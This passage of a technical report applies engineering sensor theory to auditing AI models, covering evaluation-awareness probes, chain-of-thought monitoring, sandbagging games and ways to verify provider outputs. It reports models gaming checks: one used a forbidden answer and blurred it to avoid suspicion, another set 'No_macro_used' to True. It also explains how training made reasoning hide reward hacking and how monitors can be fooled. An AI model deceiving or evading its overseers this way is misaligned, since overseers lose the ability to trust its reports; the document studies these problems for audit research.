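Some of the 16% could be false alarms. In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so 16% is well above the best estimate of the false-alarm rate but barely above its upper limit.

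The rate also depends on how many tokens the auditor reads. If reading 50 tokens produces a false alarm in 4% of transcripts, and alarms at different tokens are independent, reading 500 will produce one in about 34%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and warn against taking a rate of 20% to mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend comparing rates between conditions instead.

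The method can also miss what the model states openly. In a test for blackmail, it detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, and it found no sign of awareness even at the tokens right next to the written statement. The results also depend on which layer is read. In an experiment with a model trained to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers, this motive appeared in the output of a verbalizer applied just before the middle of the network, but not in the output of one applied two-thirds of the way through.

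In that experiment, an auditing game, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive. With the verbalizer but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. This is a real improvement, although most audits still failed.

### Written reasoning as a second sensor

When a model reasons in writing before it acts, its reasoning gives the auditor another measurement, one that anyone can read. But models leave things out of this reasoning, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes.

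For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the two sensors turn by turn. It first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, then ran the verbalizer on a token just before each of the model's responses. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. The online notes *Evaluation Awareness* report from Anthropic's chart that only the activations showed awareness in 6.5% of turns, only the text did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%.

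The claim that unspoken awareness is eight times as common as spoken awareness comes from comparing 6.5% with 0.8%. If we include the turns in which both sensors showed awareness, the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the ratio is about six.

The activation reading caught about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test (0.3 of 1.1 percentage points). Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting how many fish appear in both. The same arithmetic gives 6.8 · 1.1/0.3, so the model would have been aware in about 25% of turns rather than 7.6%. This estimate is very rough. It assumes that neither sensor gives false positives and that their misses are independent, and rounding alone puts the result anywhere from 21% to 30%. But it is a reason not to treat 7.6% as an upper limit.

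False alarms seem to be the smaller problem. The verbalizer indicated awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, and the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in higher-stakes real work. It also saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness.

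Sometimes an auditor needs only one sensor, such as the text a model writes. Mythos Preview once came across the answer to a task in database records it had been told not to read. It used the answer and widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious, writing that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". In another case, the model used a macro against instructions and then set a variable called No_macro_used to True. It didn't write why, but the verbalizer's output described a trick to get past a checker. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a checker caused this behavior.

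Activations also provided evidence about intent in the database case. Patterns associated with cheating were inactive when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, and active once the answer appeared, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident and then decided to exploit it. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internals show awareness, during some reckless actions, that those actions are transgressive.

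### What happens when training penalizes the sensor

Google learned by accident how easily a model's written reasoning can lose its value. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how the training scores a solution, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The figures for this run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

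| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Over the run, words about shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working. Relative to those signs, the words were about a third as common at the end as at the start, so a monitor calibrated at the start would have underestimated the problem by a factor of three at the end. If the signs rose in step with the shortcuts, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

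In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that set the penalty, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, although the run was small and wasn't part of any production model's training.

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and the training rewards both equally. Training against a sensor therefore changes the relation between the sensor and what it measures, even when nobody intends to falsify a reading. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The same applies to activations. If a company trains a model until a deception probe stops firing, the probe's old calibration no longer holds, whether or not the deception has stopped. Before relying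 on a sensor, an auditor should ask whether it was used in training.

Two other developments could weaken written reasoning as a sensor. First, some models can control what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. Second, some reasoning may never become text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual written sequence of steps. The result that an observer can recover the state from the tokens assumed that a model feeds back only those tokens.

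### Following a suspicion through a conversation

The measurements of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 score each turn or transcript separately, whereas an observer would combine the readings over time. For a property that is either present or absent, the observer would follow the same steps as a Kalman filter but track a probability instead of a mean and variance.

Suppose a probe fires in 60% of turns when the model suspects it is being tested and in 5% when it doesn't. A suspicion lasts from one turn to the next 95% of the time, and a new one arises in 2% of turns. The auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model suspects a test.

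| | Predicted probability | Probability after the probe fires |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 11% | 60% |
| Second turn | 58% | 94% |

A single alarm leaves much doubt, but a second in a row removes most of it. If the probe doesn't raise an alarm in the next turn, the filter lowers the probability but still takes the earlier evidence into account.

The 94% figure is correct only if false alarms are independent of each other. Suppose the user is a programmer and the probe is responding to the name of their file, "safety_test". The second alarm then has the same cause as the first and adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 58%. If a filter doesn't account for the shared cause, its confidence will climb toward certainty, as the Kalman filter's did with the biased sensor.

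An engineer who knows how fast the hidden quantity decays could use that rate to expose a constant bias. Here the corresponding numbers are the 95% and the 2%, which can't be derived from any law. An auditor could estimate them from conversations in which the suspicion was staged, but a suspicion that a model forms by itself may last longer or shorter. A filter can still be useful for smoothing out isolated false alarms, as long as nobody takes the resulting probability at face value.

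### Which readings need activations

| Question | What the auditor needs to read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model take a shortcut? | Its actions and answers | Some shortcuts are hard to recognize |
| Does it write that it suspects a test or is taking a shortcut? | Raw chain of thought | The model may leave this out, especially after training that penalized it |
| Does it say afterwards that it suspected a test? | Answers to a follow-up question | The question supplies a new clue, and the answer may be dishonest |
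| Does it suspect a test without writing so? | Activations | Nobody can check the reading against the model's actual belief |
| Did it treat an action as rule-breaking at the time? | Activations from that moment | An association with rule-breaking may not have influenced the action |

An auditor with access to a model's activations can build a probe, which takes little compute to run. Building a verbalizer also requires the model's weights, because both of its parts start as copies of the model. For Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each reading generates about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

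For a closed model, the company would therefore have to provide the verbalizer, so the auditor would rely on a sensor built by the party under audit. The auditor can at least calibrate it independently by submitting conversations with known facts, including many ordinary ones to count false alarms.

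## Validating the estimated model and finding its errors

Checking a sensor against conversations with known facts is one part of validation. Engineers also validate the model as a whole by testing it on data they did not use to fit it, studying the remaining errors, and asking whether a different model would have fitted just as well.

### The engineers' tests

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and the engineer fits d parameters to N data points. If the model has the right form, its mean squared error is about 1 − d/N on the data used for fitting and 1 + d/N on new data. Akaike's formula estimates the error on new data by multiplying the fitting error by the ratio of the second to the first. With 50 parameters and 200 points, the errors are 0.75 and 1.25, so the error on new data is 1.67 times the fitting error. Ljung also gives two other approximations of this ratio, 1 + 2d/N and 1/(1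 − d/N)², which are 1.5 and 1.78 here. For FlexHouse, with 19 parameters and roughly 1,700 readings, Akaike's factor is only 1.02.

The formula assumes that the new data are of the same kind as the old. Schoukens and Ljung advise validating on varied data that cover the model's intended use. An auditor can easily fail to do this by accident. If they write ten versions of each of 100 test scenarios and split the 1,000 prompts in half at random, nearly every scenario will appear in both halves. Validating on the second half then shows only that the results hold for reworded prompts. Setting aside whole scenarios for validation would be better.

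The next test checks the residuals for patterns. If a model has captured everything predictable, its residuals are white noise, so past residuals don't help predict the next one. Engineers compute the correlation between each residual and the one a given number of steps earlier. For 200 residuals of white noise, about 95% of these correlations fall within ±0.14. Bacher and Madsen also use the cumulated periodogram, which adds up the variance of the residuals from slow fluctuations to fast ones. White noise gives a straight line, and a bend shows the time scale on which the model fails.

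Residuals can pass this test even though the model has missed something. Suppose the true system is

y(t) = 2 · u(t) + 0.5 · u(t−1) + e(t)

where u and e are independent white noise with a variance of 1, and the engineer leaves out the middle term. The residuals are 0.5 · u(t−1) + e(t), which is white noise too. But their correlation with the previous input is 0.45, far outside ±0.14. Engineers therefore also compare the residuals with past inputs. An auditor can do the same with features of the prompts. If they predict a misconduct rate of 3% everywhere and find 1% in English and 5% in French, the average may be right, but the language explains part of the error.

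Engineers also simulate the model, feeding it its own past predictions instead of measured outputs. Suppose a system follows y(t+1) = 0.99 · y(t) + 0.01 · u(t), and the engineer estimates the first coefficient as 0.98. With a constant input of 1, the system settles at 1. Given that measured output, the model predicts that the next one will be 0.99, which is 1% off. In simulation, the model settles at 0.5. Errors also accumulate in a copy of a language model. If the copy picks the same next token as the original 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it reproduces a whole 200-token answer 13% of the time.

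The last check is whether the parameters make physical sense. In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) fit a model of a falling ball that leaves out air resistance. The best fit puts the acceleration due to gravity at 7.41 m/s², when the true value in their example is 10, so anyone who knows the true value can see that something is wrong. Auditors rarely have such a reference value. Nobody has independent knowledge of how often a given model suspects it is being tested, so an estimate of 7% looks as plausible as one of 25%.

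### A close fit with the wrong parameter

In 2014, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan published a study of a simple machine whose parameter has no well-known value. The machine turns effort x into work y. Without friction, it would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction takes a growing share:

y = 0.65x/(1 + x/20)

An engineer who overlooks the friction fits the line y = θx and interprets θ as the frictionless efficiency. The least-squares estimate of θ is the sum of x · y divided by the sum of x². With inputs spread evenly from 0 to 4, the estimate settles at 0.566, 13% too low, yet the line accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the machine's output.

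O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives estimates for several ranges of effort, with their stated standard deviations:

| Range of effort | 11 readings | 91 readings | Unlimited readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

In the middle row, the true value of 0.65 is 3 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 readings and almost 7 after 91, so more data make the engineer more certain of a wrong number. New data from the same range won't expose this structural model error, because the line fits them as well as it fits the original data.

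O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data for residuals to reveal the curve. The standard deviations in the table suggest measurement noise of about 0.25, while the true curve is never more than 0.1 from the best straight line between 0 and 4. Even a test designed for exactly this curve would probably miss it in more than half of experiments with 91 readings.

Comparing the rows works better. If the line were the right model, the estimates from the lowest and highest ranges would agree, but with 91 readings each, they differ by almost four standard errors. An auditor could similarly train one deception probe on role-play and another on coding tasks, then test each on the other's data. If each works only on its own kind of task, the probes are probably not measuring a single property.

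### Adding a term for what the model leaves out

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a remedy in 2001, which is to add an unknown function δ(x), the discrepancy, for everything the model omits:

y = θx + δ(x) + measurement error

They treated δ as a Gaussian process, a random smooth curve. Its expected value is zero everywhere before any data arrive, and the readings then shape it. On the simple machine, O'Hagan found that this makes the stated uncertainty much wider, and that more data no longer make the engineer surer of a wrong number. But the range of likely values still misses the true value of 0.65.

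The reason is that adding any number c to θ and subtracting c · x from δ(x) leaves every output unchanged. At x = 4 the machine produces 2.17, which could be 0.65 · 4 − 0.43 or 0.5 · 4 + 0.17. Unlimited readings would determine the sum of the two terms exactly, but not how much each term contributes. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) still lists this confusion between the model and its discrepancy as a source of bias.

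The sum is enough for predictions within the range of the data, but the readings provide little information about δ beyond that range. At x = 6, the machine produces 3.0. The line with the fitted θ predicts 3.4, and the line with the correct θ predicts 3.9. The fitted line is closer because its θ absorbed some of the friction. Even with the correct θ, an engineer needs to know the form of the error to extrapolate.

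Prior knowledge of that form also helps to estimate the parameter. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort grows. O'Hagan therefore required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. According to Li and Xiong, such knowledge moves the estimate from 31 readings from 0.535 to 0.641, close to the true value of 0.65. Their own method fixes the average discrepancy over some range. Assuming the average is zero over the whole range gives 0.574, while assuming this only for small efforts, where friction matters least, gives 0.629. The method gives exactly 0.65 only when they use an average calculated from the true value.

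An auditor could write the misconduct rate in deployment as the audit's rate plus a discrepancy term for everything that differs between the two. Friction always reduces a machine's work output, so the sign of its effect is known, but evaluation awareness can make the audit's rate too low or too high. Because the auditor doesn't know the sign of the discrepancy, they can use the term only to express doubt about the estimate, not to correct it.

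### Explanations that fit equally well

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm a neural network runs and the parts of the network that run it. They often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons and connections that produces a given behavior by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of such explanations rule out all but one.

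One study trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values.

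The network was small enough to try every circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly after they removed the rest of the network. These circuits had an average of 536 logic-gate interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

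The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. Two different algorithms also passed the same causal test, which is a more serious problem. Preferring the simplest explanation did not decide between them either.

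Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including that an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behavior, so it may not need to be unique. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that use different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. This is a good reply if an auditor wants to know what a model will do in situations like those tested, but it is less helpful for telling a lie from a mistake if both would lead to the same text.

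Another reply is to require more of an explanation, for example that it also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates, stating their uncertainty, and comparing them with results from networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the people's emotions. Similarly, the paper describes a probe that detected the sentiment of film reviews in the activations of a language model with random weights. If a deception probe is 80% accurate on the real model and 75% accurate on one with random weights, it is probably responding mostly to the words in the prompt.

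*Dead Salmons* also recommends more targeted interventions when several parts of a network can each produce the behavior. Suppose two neurons p and q always carry the same value, and the output is their average. On ordinary inputs, the explanations "the output is p", "the output is q" and "the output is the average" all fit perfectly. If the auditor sets p to 0 and leaves q at 1, the three explanations predict different outputs, namely 0, 1 and 0.5. This intervention is a form of excitation inside the network, and it requires permission to change activations as well as read them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly says that an interpreter can recover a set of structures that cannot be distinguished with the available access.

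For some audits, it may be enough to know whether two versions of a model work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates this without interpreting either model.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much explanations of a real language model depend on the analyst. The model was the smallest GPT-2, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices in a standard method for finding circuits, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of short statement that could go into the technical documentation the EU's AI Act requires.

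Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these chosen at random produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behavior came mainly from early layers, and the second most common (28%) was that it came mainly from late layers. The most influential choice was how to score circuits, and combinations that used the same scoring method still disagreed 59% of the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which layers mattered most, 27% of pairs still disagreed.

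The 73% doesn't estimate how often two real analysts would disagree, because analysts don't choose their settings at random, and one of the four scoring methods produced more than half of the statements. The circuits also carried some information, since random circuits of the same size disagreed more often. But even 27% is high for a method meant to supply evidence to a regulator. Mahale tested one small model on one task, so larger models may give different results.

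### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Engineers calibrate an instrument by measuring something whose value they already know. The closest equivalent in AI auditing is an auditing game, in which one team plants a property in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

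The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how a red team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a secret signal. A blue team had to find them. The blue team held the weights from the start, so it could read activations, but it could train the models only in the second phase. The table shows how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging:

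| Model | What the red team had done | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No sandbagging; it overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No sandbagging; it sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No sandbagging; a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

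The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Its stated confidence was badly calibrated, but the first-phase score doesn't prove that its methods were worse than guessing, because five coin flips would get at most one model right 19% of the time.

Most of the first-phase errors were false alarms. The red team had added the odd habits to mislead the auditors, and these habits also set off the deception probes. The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Log-probabilities might not have helped with Cedar either, because the red team had trained it to match the weaker model's log-probabilities.

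Training was much more effective. The sandbagging models showed their full ability after training on a single correct answer to a test question. But some honest models also improved, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. The blue team also ran out of time to try this on Yew, or on Oak's hacking challenges. A company that only wants to know what a model can do may not need to settle whether the model was sandbagging, since the training reveals the ability either way.

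### Results by level of access

Two games with human teams are too few to compare auditing tools. *AuditBench* provides 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviors such as flattering users or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess by showing them answers that didn't reveal the behavior and, for some models, also penalizing confessions. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

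| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation and system prompt | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditor | The same | 30.9% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | Queries without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prewritten start of an answer, with many generated prompts | Control of the start of the answer | 51.6% |
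| Steering activations toward honesty | Changing activations | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues count the first five rows as black-box access, but three of them need more control than an ordinary chat window offers. Without a second model to generate many varied prompts, those three techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than chat.

Tools that use activations helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and weren't penalized for confessing. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models trained with the penalty, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Steering toward honesty did worst because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

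Activations may still contain a lot of useful information. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool found activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The best models of late 2026 might make better use of such clues, since they are much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5.

The success rates also don't measure false alarms, which caused most of the blue team's errors in the sandbagging game. An agent can make nine false accusations and still succeed, and all 56 models have something to find. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a design that includes clean models. GPT-6 Astra looks for planted flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes, and the software hides any error messages that could reveal which models have a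 flaw.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The way a flaw enters a model strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. On the hardest group, nine of twelve tools did worse than chat alone. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors will also help with natural ones.

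Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a flaw that develops throughout training may be more spread out. Planted flaws may also be harder to find, because the people who plant them often train the model to conceal them, as Lamerton and Roger did with the secret loyalty. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models underperformed without reasoning about it, so their written reasoning contained no evidence of it. By contrast, a model that decides by itself to sandbag might write down its plan.

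An auditor who applies success rates from such games to a new model is therefore extrapolating, like an engineer who uses readings up to x = 4 to predict the machine's output at x = 6. The games are more reliable for comparing tools, as long as the tools rank the same across several ways of planting the flaw. A tool that works only on models whose flaw was planted by training on documents may be detecting traces of that training rather than the flaw.

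Natural flaws with a known cause would make better reference cases. One example is the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in Russian. If the company kept that version and a similar one without the fault, auditors who didn't know the cause could examine both and try to find it. Such cases are rare, and outsiders can use them only if the company shares both the models and the records that confirm the cause.

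## Verifying the measurements and detecting later changes

Every method described so far relies on the company to run the right model and pass on its readings unaltered. Bacher and Madsen had to account for noise in their thermometers but not for dishonesty, and most identification theory also assumes that nobody has falsified the data. In an AI audit, the company that supplies the readings has a stake in the result. It can also make honest mistakes, such as connecting the auditor to an old version of the model.

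Engineers began studying false readings after attackers started targeting control systems. In 2000, for example, an attacker took over the controllers of a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, and released a million liters of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel.

### How many false sensors an engineer can correct

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked how many sensors an attacker can control before an engineer can no longer work out the system's state. The system is linear and noise-free, and the engineer knows its equations. The attacker controls a fixed set of up to q of the p sensors and can make them report anything.

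One of their examples has a state of three numbers that move around in a circle, so that (4, 7, 1) becomes (7, 1, 4) and then (1, 4, 7). Each of three sensors reads one position. Suppose sensor 3 is false:

| | First reading | Second reading | Third reading | Starting state implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | (4, 7, 1) |
| Sensor 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | (4, 7, 1) |
| Sensor 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | (9, 9, 9) |

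After three readings, every sensor has measured all three numbers, so the two correct sensors agree and the engineer can identify the false one. Two readings wouldn't be enough, because sensor 3 could report 1 and 9. That would match sensor 2 and differ from sensor 1 on one number, and the engineer couldn't tell whether sensor 1 or sensor 3 was false.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that an engineer can correct q false sensors if and only if any two different starting states would give different true readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors. An attacker can make q of these sensors report the second state while the other q report the first. The engineer then can't tell which state is real, because either group of sensors could be the false one.

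Two states can differ on at most p sensors, so q, the number of false sensors, must be less than half of p. Three or four sensors allow for at most one false sensor, and five allow for two. For almost all linear systems, the engineer can reach this limit within as many time steps as the state has numbers. However, finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is very slow in general. In simulations of a power grid with 35 sensors, a faster approximate method always recovered the state with up to four false sensors, and more than 90% of the time with up to twelve.

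### Three signals from one server

If an auditor receives log-probabilities, activations and written reasoning from the company's server, the company can falsify all three. Adding a fourth signal from the same server would not prevent this, because the company could falsify that signal too.

The three signals have to agree with each other. An auditor who knows the output layer can calculate the log-probabilities from the final activations, which would expose a company that altered only one of the two. This check wouldn't expose a company that sent the auditor's queries to a better-behaved model, because all three signals would then be accurate measurements of that model instead of the one being audited.

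The auditor could check the measurements more independently through an ordinary customer account. Suppose the audit connection reports a 10% probability of "yes" for some prompt. If the auditor sends the same prompt to the public service 1,000 times, with the same settings, about 100 answers should be "yes", give or take 19. If 150 are "yes", the two connections don't lead to the same system. The public service also runs on the company's servers, so this check works only if the company can't tell which customer is the auditor. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might recognize benchmark questions, or randomly mix answers from the advertised model and a substitute.

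### Equations that true readings must satisfy

Engineers can also check readings without estimating the state. In the system whose two hidden quantities shrink to 0.9 and 0.5 of their value at each step, any three successive readings of their sum satisfy

y(t+2) − 1.4 · y(t+1) + 0.45 · y(t) = 0

This is a parity relation, an equation that readings from a healthy system always satisfy. For starting values of 2 and 3, the readings are 5, 3.3 and 2.37, and the left side is zero. If someone adds 1 to every reading, the readings become 6, 4.3 and 3.37, and the left side becomes 0.05, which is enough to reveal the tampering if the noise is small.

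A cleverer attacker adds 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The readings become 6, 4.2 and 3.18, and the left side is zero again. The sensor would give these same readings if the first quantity had started at 3 instead of 2.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved that this holds for linear systems in general. An attack leaves no trace if and only if the same readings could have come from normal operation with some other starting state. To stay undetected, an attacker therefore has to produce readings that the system's own laws allow, and the more those laws rule out, the less the attacker can do. A monitor that compares sensors only at a single moment ignores how the system changes over time. It misses every attack on the system itself, because such an attack changes the real state and the sensors measure that state correctly.

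Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a secret test signal doesn't help against the worst attacks, even if the attacker knows nothing about the signal, because in a linear system the signal and the attack each add their own effect to the readings. A test signal does, however, expose a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back old recordings, because the recordings don't contain the response to the new signal.

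Fresh prompts protect an auditor against replay in the same way, since a company can't use an archive of old answers to answer a question it has never seen. They don't stop the company from passing the question to another model. The proof covers only linear systems, so it doesn't show that a language model could evade every test. But an auditor of a language model has far fewer laws to check the readings against.

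### The ellipse signature

The final normalization in nearly all language models constrains their outputs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) proposed using this constraint to identify which model produced an output. Normalization rescales the last vector of activations to a fixed length, so every possible vector lies on a sphere. The output layer then stretches, rotates and shifts this sphere into an ellipsoid (the paper calls it an ellipse) that is different for each model.

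A made-up model with two activations and three tokens shows how the check works. After normalization, the activations satisfy a₁² + a₂² = 1, and the output layer computes the logits

z₁ = a₁ + a₂, z₂ = a₂ − a₁, z₃ = −2a₂

If the activations are 0.6 and 0.8, the logits are 1.4, 0.2 and −1.6. The API reports log-probabilities of −0.30, −1.50 and −3.30. A verifier who knows the output layer can then take three steps:

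1. Subtract the average log-probability, −1.70. This gives 1.4, 0.2 and −1.6 again, because these logits average zero.
2. Solve for the activations: a₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/2 = 0.6 and a₂ = −z₃/2 = 0.8.
3. Check the length of the vector: 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

Suppose someone changes the reported probabilities from 74%, 22% and 4% to 80%, 16% and 4%. The same steps give a length of 1.09, so the output didn't come from this model.

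The verifier needs the parameters of the output layer and the normalization, but not the prompt or the rest of the weights. When Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on outputs from four open models, each output was several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's. The method also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

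An outsider who wanted to forge such outputs would first have to find the ellipse. This takes d(d + 3)/2 outputs, where d is the model's width, or 8.4 million outputs for a width of 4,096. Recovering the output layer up to an unknown matrix, as Carlini and colleagues did, takes only about d outputs. Using September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs to find the ellipse would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

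The forger must then fit the ellipse, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it take 64 times as long. Extrapolating from small cases, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They call this estimate rough, and they can't rule out a faster way to forge outputs. Polynomial growth in difficulty is also much weaker protection than modern cryptographic schemes are designed to provide.

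The main weakness for an audit is that the company knows its own ellipse. It can pick any activations of the right length, such as 0.8 and 0.6, and calculate log-probabilities that pass the check without running the model. It can also change the model's behavior without changing its ellipse by retraining every layer except the output layer. A failed check is therefore good evidence that the output came from another model or that someone altered it, but a passed check is weak evidence that the model is the one the auditor tested.

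The signature doesn't reveal the prompt either. A company could add secret instructions to the prompt, and the model's outputs would still lie on the ellipse. Someone could also collect genuine outputs from different prompts and splice them into a conversation that never took place. Finlayson and colleagues suggest keeping a database of all outputs, or checking whether the earlier text can be reconstructed from later log-probabilities.

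The signature is more useful for settling disputes between a company and its customers. The law could require companies to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user then complained about a harmful answer and the company denied producing it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse, since the user couldn't have forged them. This requires the API to give users log-probabilities, and when Finlayson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did, for just a few models. If the API reports log-probabilities for fewer tokens than the model's width, the third party can still sometimes rule a model out but can't confirm that it produced the answer.

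### Running the audit in a sealed machine

A secure enclave deals with the company's control of the server more directly. The company loads its weights into a protected area of the hardware, and the auditor loads the test. Neither can see what the other has loaded. Before the test starts, in a step called attestation, the chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running, and both sides can check that statement.

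Tlaie and Farrell suggested enclaves for remote audits because they considered on-site evaluations preferable but not yet feasible. Tlaie's group at the think tank Pour Demain has since tested one with GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Both work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave software.

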